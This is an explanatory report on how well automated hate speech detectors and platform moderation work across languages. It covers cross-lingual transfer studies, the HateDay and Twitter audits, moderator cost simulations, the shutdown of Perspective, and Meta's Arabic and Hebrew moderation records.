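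Stronger models may not always widen the gap. The evidence that they do comes from two versions of one model and a third model from another family, all much smaller than today's leading systems. The results from Ng and colleagues suggest the reverse. For each of the four strongest models they tested, scores differed by less than 9 points between the best and worst of the four South-East Asian languages, while for the other eight the difference was 9 to 20 points. A model may need some minimum competence in a language before more capability helps, and the guard models may not have reached it in Arabic or romanised Hindi.

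The guard models were also doing a task they weren't designed for. They normally judge whether a request to a chatbot is unsafe under a broad policy, but here they had to judge hate speech, with each case presented as a user's request. That may account for some of PolyGuard's very high rate of false positives. It is a less convincing explanation for the results in Arabic, where the models did far worse than in English on the same task.

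### How much of a gap is chance

Sampling error can make some languages look better or worse than others even if a detector performs equally well in all of them, yet comparisons like these usually end by highlighting the best and worst languages. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts in each of ten languages, and a test includes 100 harmless posts per language. Each measured rate will have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points (the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 100). On average, the highest and lowest of ten such rates are about 3.1 standard deviations apart, so the test will show a gap of about 9 points even though the true rates are equal.

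*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* uses simulations to estimate the figure at 9.2 points. It falls to 4.6 with 400 cases per language and rises to 11.1 with 100 cases in each of 20 languages. Resampling the test data many times, the usual way to estimate the gap's margin of error, works badly here. When the true gap was 10 points, the resulting 95% intervals contained it only 64% to 76% of the time.

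The researchers recommend comparing the observed gap between languages with the gap that chance would produce. They shuffled the results among the languages thousands of times and recorded the gap after each shuffle. They moved whole templates together, because a detector that misjudges one case from a template tends to misjudge the others. The 140 implicit hate cases in each language come from only about 20 templates, so they carry much less information than 140 independent cases would.

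The gaps between languages in missed implicit hate were too large to be chance. The large Qwen3Guard missed 68.6 percentage points more of it in Hindi than in English, compared with about 23.5 points expected from chance. With Hindi excluded, the gap between Arabic and English was 54.9 points, compared with 20.1 expected. For harmless cases, neither the large Qwen3Guard nor PolyGuard had a gap larger than chance would produce. This weakens one of the paper's main findings, that PolyGuard both over-flags and under-protects Arabic most. PolyGuard missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi, but its 69% rate of flagging harmless Arabic cases, the highest of the eleven languages, could easily be due to chance.

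If a detector has a 10% error rate in most languages and 20% in one, a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the error rate there is 15%, the test needs about 800. A ranking of 20 languages based on 100 cases each would therefore mostly reflect chance.

### What written cases leave out

Few harmless posts in a feed resemble hate, so a false-positive rate of 60% on look-alikes doesn't mean that a platform wrongly deletes 60% of harmless posts. About 70% of the test cases are hateful, so precision on them is almost no guide to precision on a feed.

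The test cases are short, grammatical and complete in themselves, averaging nine words in HateCheck. Real users misspell words, answer earlier messages and refer to things only their friends know about. Templates make the cases less realistic by repeating the same sentence with different names, and translated templates can produce sentences that nobody would write. Native speakers can remove the worst of these, but a sentence translated from English may still reflect an English idea of what an insult is. HateCheck has also been public for years, so newer systems may have trained on its cases, which would inflate their scores.

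None of the eleven languages in the October test has as few resources as Tigrinya or Oromo, so the test probably understates how badly detectors perform in smaller languages. AfriHate partly fills this gap with real tweets in 15 African languages. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, model performance on AfriHate depended heavily on the language. But the posts differ between languages, so a low score could reflect a weak detector, difficult posts or inconsistent labels.

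### Learning hate from another language

Few languages have large labelled datasets, so developers often train a detector in English and use it in other languages. This is called cross-lingual transfer, or zero-shot transfer if the detector sees no labelled examples in the new language. Nozza (2021) tested zero-shot transfer in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* and found that models mistook harmless taboo exclamations for signs of hate. In an Italian example from Nozza's slides, a complaint about a broken washing machine ends with *porca puttana*. The phrase literally means something like "pig whore", but Italians use it roughly as English speakers use "damn it". A model that has learned to associate words for prostitutes with hatred of women will flag the complaint as hateful.

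*Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (2022) reports that transfer between languages failed in four of the six pairings of training and test language for detecting hate against women. In those four, macro-F1 was more than 25% below that of a model trained in the test language.

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They took existing datasets in 14 languages, trained a separate model on each and tested every model on all 14, giving 196 scores. The extract below shows macro-F1 for Gemma 4, one of three models they used.

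| Tested on | Trained on Urdu | Trained on Hindi | Trained on Bengali | Trained on English | Trained on French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 88 | 71 | 73 | 56 | 53 |
| Hindi | 84 | 84 | 71 | 64 | 47 |
| Bengali | 80 | 71 | 78 | 60 | 43 |
| English | 53 | 51 | 51 | 97 | 83 |
| French | 51 | 49 | 35 | 81 | 95 |

Most of the test sets were about half hateful, so random guessing would score about 50 and giving every post the same label would score about 33. The Bengali-trained model was therefore no better than random guessing in French. The Urdu-trained model did as well in Hindi as the Hindi-trained one and slightly better in Bengali.

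Training on thousands of labelled English posts seems to have added nothing for the ten languages other than English, French, German and Spanish. Across those ten, the English-trained Gemma 4 averaged 58.9, while the same model with no hate speech training, only a prompt, averaged 59.5.

Models tended to transfer better between similar languages. Transfer scores had a correlation of 0.46 with linguistic similarity, compared with 0.35 for overlap in the years the datasets came from. Subject matter probably affects transfer too. Models detected open abuse well across languages, and one trained on Persian caught a French post wishing death on a "filthy race". A model trained on Spanish missed a Chinese post that demeaned women through an allusion to an emperor's ruined reputation, while training on Korean helped with posts of this sort. Bokaei and colleagues hypothesise that shared culture explains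 some of this.

### Pooling languages or grouping them

Bokaei and colleagues compared training LLaMA 3, another open model, on all the languages together, on each language alone, and on clusters of languages that had transferred well to one another. In the "equal shares" column, each language contributed 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts.

| Language | Own data only | All 14 languages | All 14, equal shares | Cluster |
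|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Korean | 75 | 71 | 73 | 75 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |

Pooling the training data raised scores for the European languages but lowered them by 16 points each for Persian and Malay. Larger datasets drowning out smaller ones doesn't explain these losses well. Bengali had as many training posts as English and still lost 13 points. When the languages had equal shares of the training data, Persian kept nearly all its posts and still lost 13 points.

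Differences between the datasets may have mattered more. The Persian dataset counts attacks on people's political beliefs, social class and appearance as hate, while the Turkish one focuses on threats and incitement to violence. A model trained on both has to learn two definitions of hate.

Training on clusters raised scores by an average of about 3 points over training on each language's own data. The gain is modest but much better than pooling achieved, and two Gemma models showed the same pattern. One weakness is that Bokaei and colleagues chose the clusters using scores on the same test sets they later used to measure the gains. They also left one language out of each of the three largest clusters, trained on the rest and tested on the missing language, and most of the gains remained. For Hindi and Bengali, however, this check uses baselines of 80 and 70 instead of the 85 and 79 in the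 main results. Against the main baselines, the held-out scores of 83 and 73 would be losses.

The scores also measure agreement with labels that are sometimes doubtful. One of the paper's examples of successful transfer is a Malay post complaining that car drivers squeeze motorcyclists and then act clueless. The dataset labels it hate, and a model trained on Indonesian gave it the same label. The post doesn't attack anyone for a group characteristic, so the prediction is a false positive, but it was scored as correct.

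### The same text, scored in German

Translation is another way to hold the content constant. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found that Perspective gave tweets from Germany, Austria and Switzerland a median toxicity of 0.075, compared with 0.023 for other European countries. To check whether the German-language tweets were actually more toxic, they machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The median was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English.

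Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation into English, which suggests that the translation software did not soften the insults. When the team translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher. German summaries of Wikipedia pages also scored higher than English summaries of the same pages, although these summaries contain few insults in any language.

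Median scores are low in both languages, so most German tweets would not be deleted. But the gap between German and English scores was largest at the top of the scale. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, a platform would remove about ten times as many of the tweets in German as in English translation.

The German model also seems to have malfunctioned. A few exact scores made up more than 10% of all German results, while scores in other languages were spread smoothly. Umlauts weren't the cause, because German tweets without them showed the same spikes and Swedish tweets, which also use ä and ö, didn't. The researchers couldn't look inside Perspective to investigate further.

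The scores date from 2022 and 2023. Nogara and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the tweets, so we don't know from this study how many of the extra removals would have been mistakes. The Italian and English scores agreed with each other, so the German scores are more likely to be wrong. A higher threshold for German would reduce the false positives, but it wouldn't fix the spikes, because tweets with exactly the same score would still all be kept or all be removed.

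## Detectors on ordinary posts, and outside audits of platforms

Written test cases show which sentences a detector misclassifies, but not how often such sentences turn up in a feed. To find out how detectors perform on ordinary posts, Tonneau and colleagues built *HateDay*, a set of 240,000 tweets, from a record of all 375 million tweets posted in one 24-hour period in September 2022. They removed retweets, then drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

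The team ran three kinds of detector on these tweets: Perspective, up to five popular open classifiers for each language or country, and two small language models. Average precision was 9.4% across all detectors, languages and countries, compared with 40% on existing research datasets and 87.2% on the HateCheck functional tests.

Much of this drop occurs because hateful posts are much rarer in *HateDay* than in the functional tests. Guessing would score only about 0.7% on *HateDay* but about 70% on the functional tests, so 9.4% is roughly thirteen times better than guessing, while 87.2% is only a little better. Even so, a platform that deleted whatever these detectors flagged would be deleting mostly harmless tweets.

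The table gives average precision for Perspective and for the best open classifier in each language. The functional tests don't cover Indonesian or Turkish.

| Language | Perspective, functional tests | Perspective, ordinary tweets | Best open classifier, ordinary tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 96.9% | 37.7% | 16.0% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 34.1% | 11.6% |
| German | 96.0% | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
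| Indonesian | – | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Arabic | 89.6% | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| English | 95.1% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| Turkish | – | 6.5% | 1.9% |

The best detector in each language averages 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across the other three. French and Spanish account for much of that gap, and English did no better than Arabic. The Turkish result is especially poor because Perspective didn't officially support Turkish, though it still beat the open Turkish classifier. All these figures are rough because some samples contain very few hateful tweets (31 for Kenya, for example). The margin of error for Arabic runs from about 5% to 16%.

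The amount of labelled data doesn't explain the gap between languages here, because researchers have labelled about 590,000 posts in English and only 18,000 in French. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that the match between research datasets and real hate matters more. Across the twelve languages and countries, detectors did better where the datasets covered the same groups that people attacked on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76). The biggest mismatch was political hate, which made up 66% of the hate in German tweets but gets little attention in research. Twelve data points are too few to establish the cause, but the finding suggests that another 100,000 labelled English posts about the groups already covered might not help much.

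### What the detectors flagged by mistake

The team read the highest-scoring tweets. In each language or country, about a third of the top 50 were offensive but not hateful. For Arabic, English, Portuguese, Kenya and the United States, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the very top of the ranking. Insults share much of their vocabulary with hate but are far more common. They appear 2.5 times as often as hate in French tweets and 19 times as often in Portuguese ones.

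Many of the neutral tweets with high scores quoted or mentioned hate. One read "was it the political scientist saying that Ukrainians are 'subhumans'?" Others differed from hateful tweets by only a few letters, such as a tweet calling emigration (not immigration) a catastrophe. Some were replies that nobody could judge without seeing the rest of the conversation.

Even a list of phrases that look safe to ban can produce mostly false positives. For their 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that call for killing a group, such as "death to Jews" in several languages. They read the 90 matches and found only 5 real calls for violence.

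Tonneau and colleagues also looked at the hateful tweets the detectors missed, meaning those outside the top 1% of scores. Attacks on political groups were overrepresented among these in ten of the twelve samples, and attacks based on gender in seven. Tweets that annotators had disagreed on were also more common among the misses, so some of the misses may be tweets whose label was doubtful.

### Two estimates of how common hate is

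For the 2026 audit, the same group enlarged the sample to 540,000 tweets from the same day. For each language and country, they took 30,000 random tweets and another 15,000 drawn in proportion to early likes, replies and shares. They estimated the average prevalence of hate at 0.29%, less than half the 0.7% in *HateDay*.

Sampling explains little of this difference, because both estimates use random tweets from one day. The two averages differ in coverage, since the 0.7% includes the four countries (India alone was at 1.7%) and the 0.29% covers only the eight languages. But the definition of hate probably matters most, because the audit followed Twitter's policy and left out attacks on political groups, which *HateDay* counted. *HateDay* found that 1.0% of German tweets were hateful. Removing the 66% of those that were political leaves about 0.34%, not far from the audit's 0.25%. The audit's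 first author also reviewed every tweet that any annotator had called hateful and corrected labels that didn't fit the policy, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

Changing the definition also changed which detector scored best. On the Nigerian tweets in *HateDay*, a classifier built for Nigeria scored 30.9% and Perspective 8.6%. The same group built the classifier and *HateDay*, using partly the same definition and annotator instructions for both. In the audit, Perspective was the best detector for Nigeria, at 5%. The Nigerian sample had only 51 hateful tweets, so these scores are uncertain, but the local classifier's lead on *HateDay* may have come largely from the shared definition.

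At the rate the audit found, someone who reads 200 tweets a day in chronological order would see one hateful tweet about every two days. A French or Turkish reader would see about one a day, and a Portuguese reader one every five days. In a UNESCO survey, nearly two-thirds of internet users said they often encounter hate speech online. Feeds that favour divisive posts could explain part of the difference. People also probably count many posts as hate speech that Twitter's policy didn't.

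### Who removed the missing tweets

Five months after the tweets were posted, the team asked Twitter's data service which of them still existed. Of the 706 hateful tweets in the random samples for the eight languages, 144 (20.4%) were gone. These data don't show that Twitter removed a fifth of hateful tweets.

Twitter had suspended the author's account for 8.6% of the hateful tweets. Another 11.8% had been deleted individually, and the data service doesn't show whether Twitter or the author deleted them. People often delete their own tweets out of regret or embarrassment, or to tidy up. In Turkish, 18.5% of the hateful tweets had been deleted individually and only 4.6% were missing because of suspensions. Turkish users may just have deleted more of their own tweets, perhaps for fear of the authorities, though the audit provides no evidence on motives.

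Even a suspension may have nothing to do with hate. Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users in the sample who had posted a hateful tweet and 8.2% of those who hadn't. Many of the suspended users in the second group were probably spammers, so it is more useful to compare hateful tweets with other tweets. After allowing for factors such as language and whether the tweet was a reply, hateful tweets were 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear, with a margin of error from −0.4 to +5.6. Compared directly with neutral tweets, scams were 29 points more likely to disappear and sexual content 17 points, while the difference for hate was close to zero.

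So Twitter was probably doing very little about hate in particular. The audit is less informative about whether Twitter prioritized the worst hate. Twelve of the 60 violent tweets were gone, almost exactly the same share as for the non-violent ones, but with so few violent tweets the test could only have detected a gap of about 15 points or more. Twitter may also have removed some tweets in the ten minutes before the researchers collected them, and it changed owners one month into the five-month period. The team argues that neither would change the main result, partly because explicit calls for violence were still up after the first ten minutes.

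The audit can't show how much harmless speech Twitter removed by mistake. To estimate that, researchers would need to know which of the missing neutral tweets Twitter had deleted and why.

### Would more reviewers be enough?

Like the other detectors in the audit, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 did not achieve both high precision and high recall. It caught much of the hate but also flagged a great many harmless tweets. The prompt may partly explain this, because it counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, whereas the annotators' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence. The result is weak evidence about what language models can do, since the team tried only one prompt and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1.

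Because about half of the hateful tweets still ranked in the top 3.2% of scores, the team simulated a system in which software ranks the tweets and people decide. Three people read each tweet, at 100 tweets an hour, so in an eight-hour day each moderator adds about 267 to the number reviewed. Reviewers start with the tweets that have the highest value of

hate score × log(1 + early engagement)

where early engagement is the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. The team measured success by the share of engagement with hateful tweets that reviewers would prevent.

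With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, reviewers would prevent an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across the six languages with staffing figures. They would do fairly well in English, French and German but prevent almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing 80% in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators and 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Reaching that level in English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue. In German it would cost about $21 million a year, less than half of the €50 million maximum fine under the German law then in force. Reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets, including those that nobody engages with, would cost 16.6% of revenue.

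The researchers conclude that "Persistent hate reflects resource allocation, not technical limits." The costs support this conclusion for English and German. Twitter could have afforded to do much more, and using a single reviewer per tweet would cut the estimated cost by two-thirds. For other languages, resources and technical limits cannot be separated, because a weak detector makes review expensive. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German to get the same result.

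Turkish is the clearest case in which poor detection is hard to blame on the vagueness of hate speech. Annotators agreed with each other more on Turkish tweets than on those in any other language (a kappa of 0.65), yet the best detector's average precision was just 2%. Spanish had the lowest agreement (0.36) but an average precision of 28%. The problem in Turkish looks like a technical limit, which spending on better software might fix more cheaply than spending on reviewers.

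Three features of the simulation also make review look better than it would be in practice:

- It ranks tweets partly by their engagement in the first ten minutes, and then counts that same engagement as prevented. In reality those likes and shares would already have happened. The figure is only a stand-in for later exposure, and it is too high if early engagement predicts later engagement badly.
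- A tweet with no early engagement gets a ranking value of zero, because log(1) is zero. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had none. A threat in a reply that only its target reads would go to the bottom of the queue, though it may do that person more harm than a popular insult does to anyone.
- It assumes that reviewers never delete anything by mistake.

The last of these matters most for false positives. The 21,700 moderators would read about 5.8 million tweets a day, but users posted only about 225,000 hateful ones in these languages. At least 5.5 million of the tweets under review would therefore be harmless, and many would be the insults and quotations that had scored high. If panels of three wrongly deleted just 1% of them, users would lose about 55,000 harmless tweets a day. The team recommends clear guidelines and several independent reviews to limit such errors. The costings show that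 Twitter could have afforded to find more hate, but it is still unclear whether it could have done so without deleting a lot of legitimate speech.

The argument from fines is also weakest where review is most expensive. The team compares the cost of review with the maximum penalties in Britain, Germany and the European Union, but Arabic and Turkish, the most expensive languages to review, mostly fall outside those laws. A platform concerned only with fines therefore has little reason to pay for reviewing them.

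### Commercial services and language models

Smaller platforms and news sites often buy moderation from another company. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, using posts from four datasets. The services often relied on group names, such as "black", to predict hate speech. All of them missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQ people. They also flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs and posts about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

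The posts came from research datasets, so the audit can't show how often these errors happen on a real site. But the pattern matches the one in the functional tests, and companies sell these products as ready to use. Changing the threshold won't help a site much if a post that mentions gay people scores higher than a coded attack on them. The researchers ask providers to give better guidance on thresholds and be more open about their services' errors.

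When customers use a general language model as a detector, the verdict depends on which model they choose. In its review of earlier work, *xList-Hate* (2026) reports that language models often disagree markedly about the same post. One site could therefore remove a post that another site with the same written policy leaves up.

Experiments with personas support the same conclusion, though their numbers are odd. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) gave four language models 16 personality types to adopt and had them label posts from three English datasets. The labels varied with both the model and the personality. On CREHate, the five-country dataset, the answers of one small model, Ministral-8B, often differed from the human label on 70% of posts or more. CREHate asks a yes-or-no question, so random guessing would differ on only about half. A model could score this badly by calling nearly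 everything hateful or by ignoring the required answer format. Either way, the figure is better evidence that a careless set-up can ruin a detector than that language models in general disagree with people 70% of the time.

### Judging posts in translation

Leaked documents suggest that Facebook ran borderline posts in languages other than English through Google Translate so that English-speaking reviewers could judge them. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Lien and Vishwanath took four Mandarin posts from these documents, together with Facebook's translations. They asked readers in Taiwan whether the originals broke rules against things like hate speech and violence, and asked readers in the United States the same about the translations.

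Google translated one post meaning "You go die" as "Monkey", so an English-speaking reviewer would have no way of knowing that it was abusive. The two groups' answers differed significantly overall, and Lien and Vishwanath recommend asking users who speak the language to help judge flagged posts.

The example is more convincing than the statistics, which cover only four posts. The American readers differed from the Taiwanese ones in country as well as language, and all were ordinary users, not trained moderators. The survey included harmless sentences such as "Happy birthday, son!" to catch careless answers, and the researchers dropped anyone who marked two or more of these as violations. That removed 36% of the American readers and 12% of the Taiwanese ones, so the two groups may not have been equally careful. Most importantly, the study tested what readers thought, not what Facebook removed,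 so it shows how a translation can mislead a reviewer but not how often this happened.

### Deleted comments in France, Germany and Sweden

Researchers can also look for over-blocking by tracking which comments disappear. For The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), researchers collected about 1.28 million comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels, 20 in each of three countries, over two weeks in the summer of 2023 and recorded which ones disappeared. Legal experts judged whether the deleted comments were illegal. The Future of Free Speech is a think tank that campaigns for free expression, so it has a stake in the findings.

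| | Comments that disappeared | Share of these that were legal |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% |

On average, more than half of the deleted comments were ordinary opinions with no attack in them. The think tank suggests that removing too much legal speech may be a bigger problem than leaving illegal speech up. It also suggests that the threat of fines under Germany's Network Enforcement Act might have led platforms to delete too much, which could explain the high German figures.

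The study can't establish either point, because the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. The think tank cites Meta's reports from that year, in which the company itself found between 88.8% and 94.8% of the content it acted on. But that figure only compares Meta's own detection with user reports, so it doesn't show how many comments page owners or commenters deleted. YouTube must have deleted some of the comments on its platform itself, because Google reported removing more than 853 million comments worldwide in the first quarter of 2023. Nobody outside the company can say what share of the German, French or Swedish deletions YouTube made.

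Legality is also the wrong standard for a false positive, because platforms ban spam and a good deal of legal hate speech, and a page owner may delete comments for being off topic. Nearly all the deleted comments were legal, but illegal comments are so rare that this would also have been true if people had deleted comments at random.

The German law is a poor explanation for the German numbers. It applied to both platforms, yet comments disappeared from the German YouTube channels about twenty times as often as from the German Facebook pages. Differences between the platforms, or between the people who run the channels, must matter more. The study does show that a lot of ordinary opinion disappears from these pages and that the public cannot find out why. Only a quarter of the pages published their own moderation rules.

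These findings are more compatible with the Twitter audit than they seem. A platform can leave most hate up even when most of the comments it deletes are harmless, because one kind of error doesn't cancel the other.

### The closure of Perspective

Perspective was the best detector in seven of the eight languages in *HateDay*, and in all eight in the 2026 audit. Jigsaw will switch it off on 31 December 2026. The company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to progress in AI and less demand for a separate tool of this kind, and says Jigsaw won't help users move to another service.

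Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. Developers sent it short texts and got back scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and related qualities such as insults, threats and attacks on identity. It was free, quick and available in 18 languages. Publishers including the *New York Times* used it in their comment sections, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers compared it with other detectors in 83 of these papers, used it to measure toxicity in online debate in 50, to grade the output of language models in 61, and to filter training text for such models in 29.

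These results were already hard to reproduce before the closure, because Jigsaw retrained the models without giving researchers version numbers to cite. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test by Pozzobon and colleagues, who ran an old set of prompts through a newer version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed. A researcher who compared a 2020 score with a 2023 score might have concluded that a language model had become less toxic when only the measuring tool had changed.

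After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat such a test, but some scores will survive. The 2026 audit's files include scores for its tweets, and Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Other researchers can use these to check old calculations or compare a new detector with Perspective on the same posts, but not to score new posts or run new functional tests. The archive also contains identifiers instead of texts, so if a tweet has been deleted, researchers may be unable to read the text that was scored.

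Researchers now probably won't find out why Perspective scored German text as more toxic than its English translation, or why an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97, a case Hartmann and colleagues mention. Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were or what instructions each group received, so researchers can't trace either gap to its source. Hartmann and colleagues have asked the company to release the models, the guidelines and the remaining scores.

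Perspective's closure also affects the case for human review, because it would make review more expensive. The audit's simulation ranked tweets with the best detector for each language, which was Perspective every time. Without it, an outside group running the same system on new French or Spanish tweets would have to use open classifiers, which had less than half of Perspective's average precision in *HateDay*. Reviewers would then have to read more harmless posts to find the same amount of hate.

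None of the replacements solves the reproducibility problem. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers only seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but customers reach it through a name that always points to the latest model, so its scores can change without notice, as Perspective's did. Open guard models such as Llama Guard have fixed weights that anyone can keep, but others can't repeat a study's results unless the researchers publish the exact policy they gave the model.

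Perspective's errors may also outlast it. Developers used it to remove "toxic" text before training language models, and it flagged too much African American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs. Hartmann and colleagues argue that models trained on the remaining text understand these communities less well. A platform that uses one of these models as a detector may flag a friendly use of a slur partly because Perspective removed most of the friendly examples. Researchers also often used Perspective to evaluate the models, which would have hidden the problem because a model with the same errors would have scored well. The evidence for this over-filtering is good, but its effect on today's detectors is unclear because few developers publish what they filtered out.

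## What platforms' own records show

Outside researchers can see that a post has disappeared, but only the platform has records of who deleted it, which software flagged it and whether a reviewer agreed. Most of the public records are Meta's. Some were leaked, some appeared in a review that Meta commissioned, and the rest come from its own reports. The people behind each source had different reasons for choosing what to include.

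### The documents leaked in 2021

Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in May 2021, gave the US Securities and Exchange Commission internal presentations, reports and message-board posts. A group of news organisations then obtained the redacted copies that her lawyers had sent to Congress. Facebook's staff had written the documents for one another, often to warn of a problem or argue for more resources, so they had little reason to flatter the company and some reason to dwell on its failures. A whistleblower is also likely to choose documents that support the complaint.

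The most quoted figure from the leak, that Facebook got Arabic posts wrong 77% of the time, concerns terrorism enforcement, not hate speech. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (MPR News, 2021), an Associated Press story, attributes the errors to moderators who flagged harmless Arabic posts as terrorist content. Lien and Vishwanath attribute them to algorithms, as does *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), an article for EFF.

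It is also unclear what the 77% is a percentage of. Probably 77% of the posts Facebook marked as terrorist content were harmless, since flagging 77% of all harmless Arabic posts would have meant deleting most of what Arabic speakers wrote. Precision would then be 23%, or more than three wrong marks for each correct one. Even so, the figure covers one kind of rule-breaking in one language several years ago and doesn't measure the error rate of hate speech detectors.

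The documents about hate speech mostly describe missing tools. In 2020 Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo, two of Ethiopia's main languages, according to a Reuters investigation on TechCentral. In 2021 staff noted that it had none for Pashto or Urdu either. Facebook had not translated its rules into Dari or Pashto, and it had no list of Afghan slurs from which to build a filter. MultiLingual's *Facebook linguistic gaps allow hate speech to spread, don't match demographic realities* cites Politico's finding that Facebook removed less than 1% of hate speech in Afghanistan. The main harm to these users was therefore abuse that Facebook did not remove.

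Facebook answered that it had since built classifiers for Amharic, Oromo and Urdu, and that native speakers reviewed posts in more than 70 languages. In one document, staff had blamed a "lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers" for anti-Muslim posts staying up in India, but a spokesperson said Facebook had added hate speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020. Both statements could be true if the classifiers existed but caught very little. Facebook declined to say in how many countries it had no working hate speech classifier.

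Human review had gaps too. According to one document, the Arabic reviewers included very few or no speakers of Yemeni, Libyan and Gulf Arabic. The Associated Press reported that most of the Arabic reviewers were Moroccan. Civil society groups also found a defect that hid the text accompanying some reported photos and videos, so the review system missed death threats written there. They said Facebook fixed it in 2020. Moderation may have improved in some countries since the leak. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* reports that Facebook had deleted over half of the serious hate speech the group found there before the group intervened.

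### May 2021 in Arabic and Hebrew

Fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021 led to complaints that Facebook and Instagram were silencing Palestinians. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that rules on disputed moderation decisions, called for an independent review of whether Meta's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew was biased. Meta commissioned the review from BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, which published it in September 2022. BSR interviewed Meta employees and affected users, read individual cases and analysed internal data.

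BSR published no error rates because it judged the data too poor for detailed disclosure. Meta also had no estimate of how much rule-breaking content came from Israel or from the Palestinian territories. BSR's conclusions therefore describe the direction of the errors but not their size, and most concern the rules on terrorism and incitement.

The review found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. This does not show that the Arabic software was less precise. As in the comparison of India and Kenya, a group that breaks the rules more often can have more mistaken removals per user even when precision is equal, and BSR acknowledges that it had no data on how often each group broke them.

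But the review gives other reasons to suspect the Arabic system. Meta may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. Its classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because they learned from those reviewers' decisions and would have reproduced their mistakes. Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so a Hebrew reviewer usually knew both the language and the context.

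In Hebrew, the bigger problem was missed abuse. Meta had a hostile speech classifier for Arabic but none for Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. BSR also found that Meta had wrongly penalised some Israelis and left up Arabic posts inciting violence. Cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language to handle them.

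The blocked hashtag was a simpler mistake. An outsourced worker for Meta copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a block list. Instagram then hid the hashtag from search, although people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), a longer version of the Associated Press story, reports that Facebook had blamed its algorithms, but replacing the classifier would not have prevented this error. BSR recommended that Meta's own staff approve new entries on such lists.

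Some of the imbalance would remain even if the software made no errors. US terrorism lists focus heavily on groups that identify as Muslim, and Meta's rules follow those lists. Hamas governed Gaza, and Meta's policy had no exception for praising a listed group's work in government, so Palestinians could break the policy with political comments that had no Israeli equivalent. Those violations also carried heavier penalties than hate speech.

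BSR found no intentional bias. Some readers will discount that because Meta paid for the review, but BSR's other conclusions were awkward for the company. In a final update, Meta (2025) reported that it had fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations, but it refused to endorse any of the findings. In November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, it began sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. Meta says it expects this to reduce errors, but the update includes no data on whether it has. Citing limited resources, Meta dropped BSR's proposal to track hate by the group attacked, so it still can't say whether antisemitic or anti-Arab posts became more common.

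### Fewer mistakes, or fewer removals

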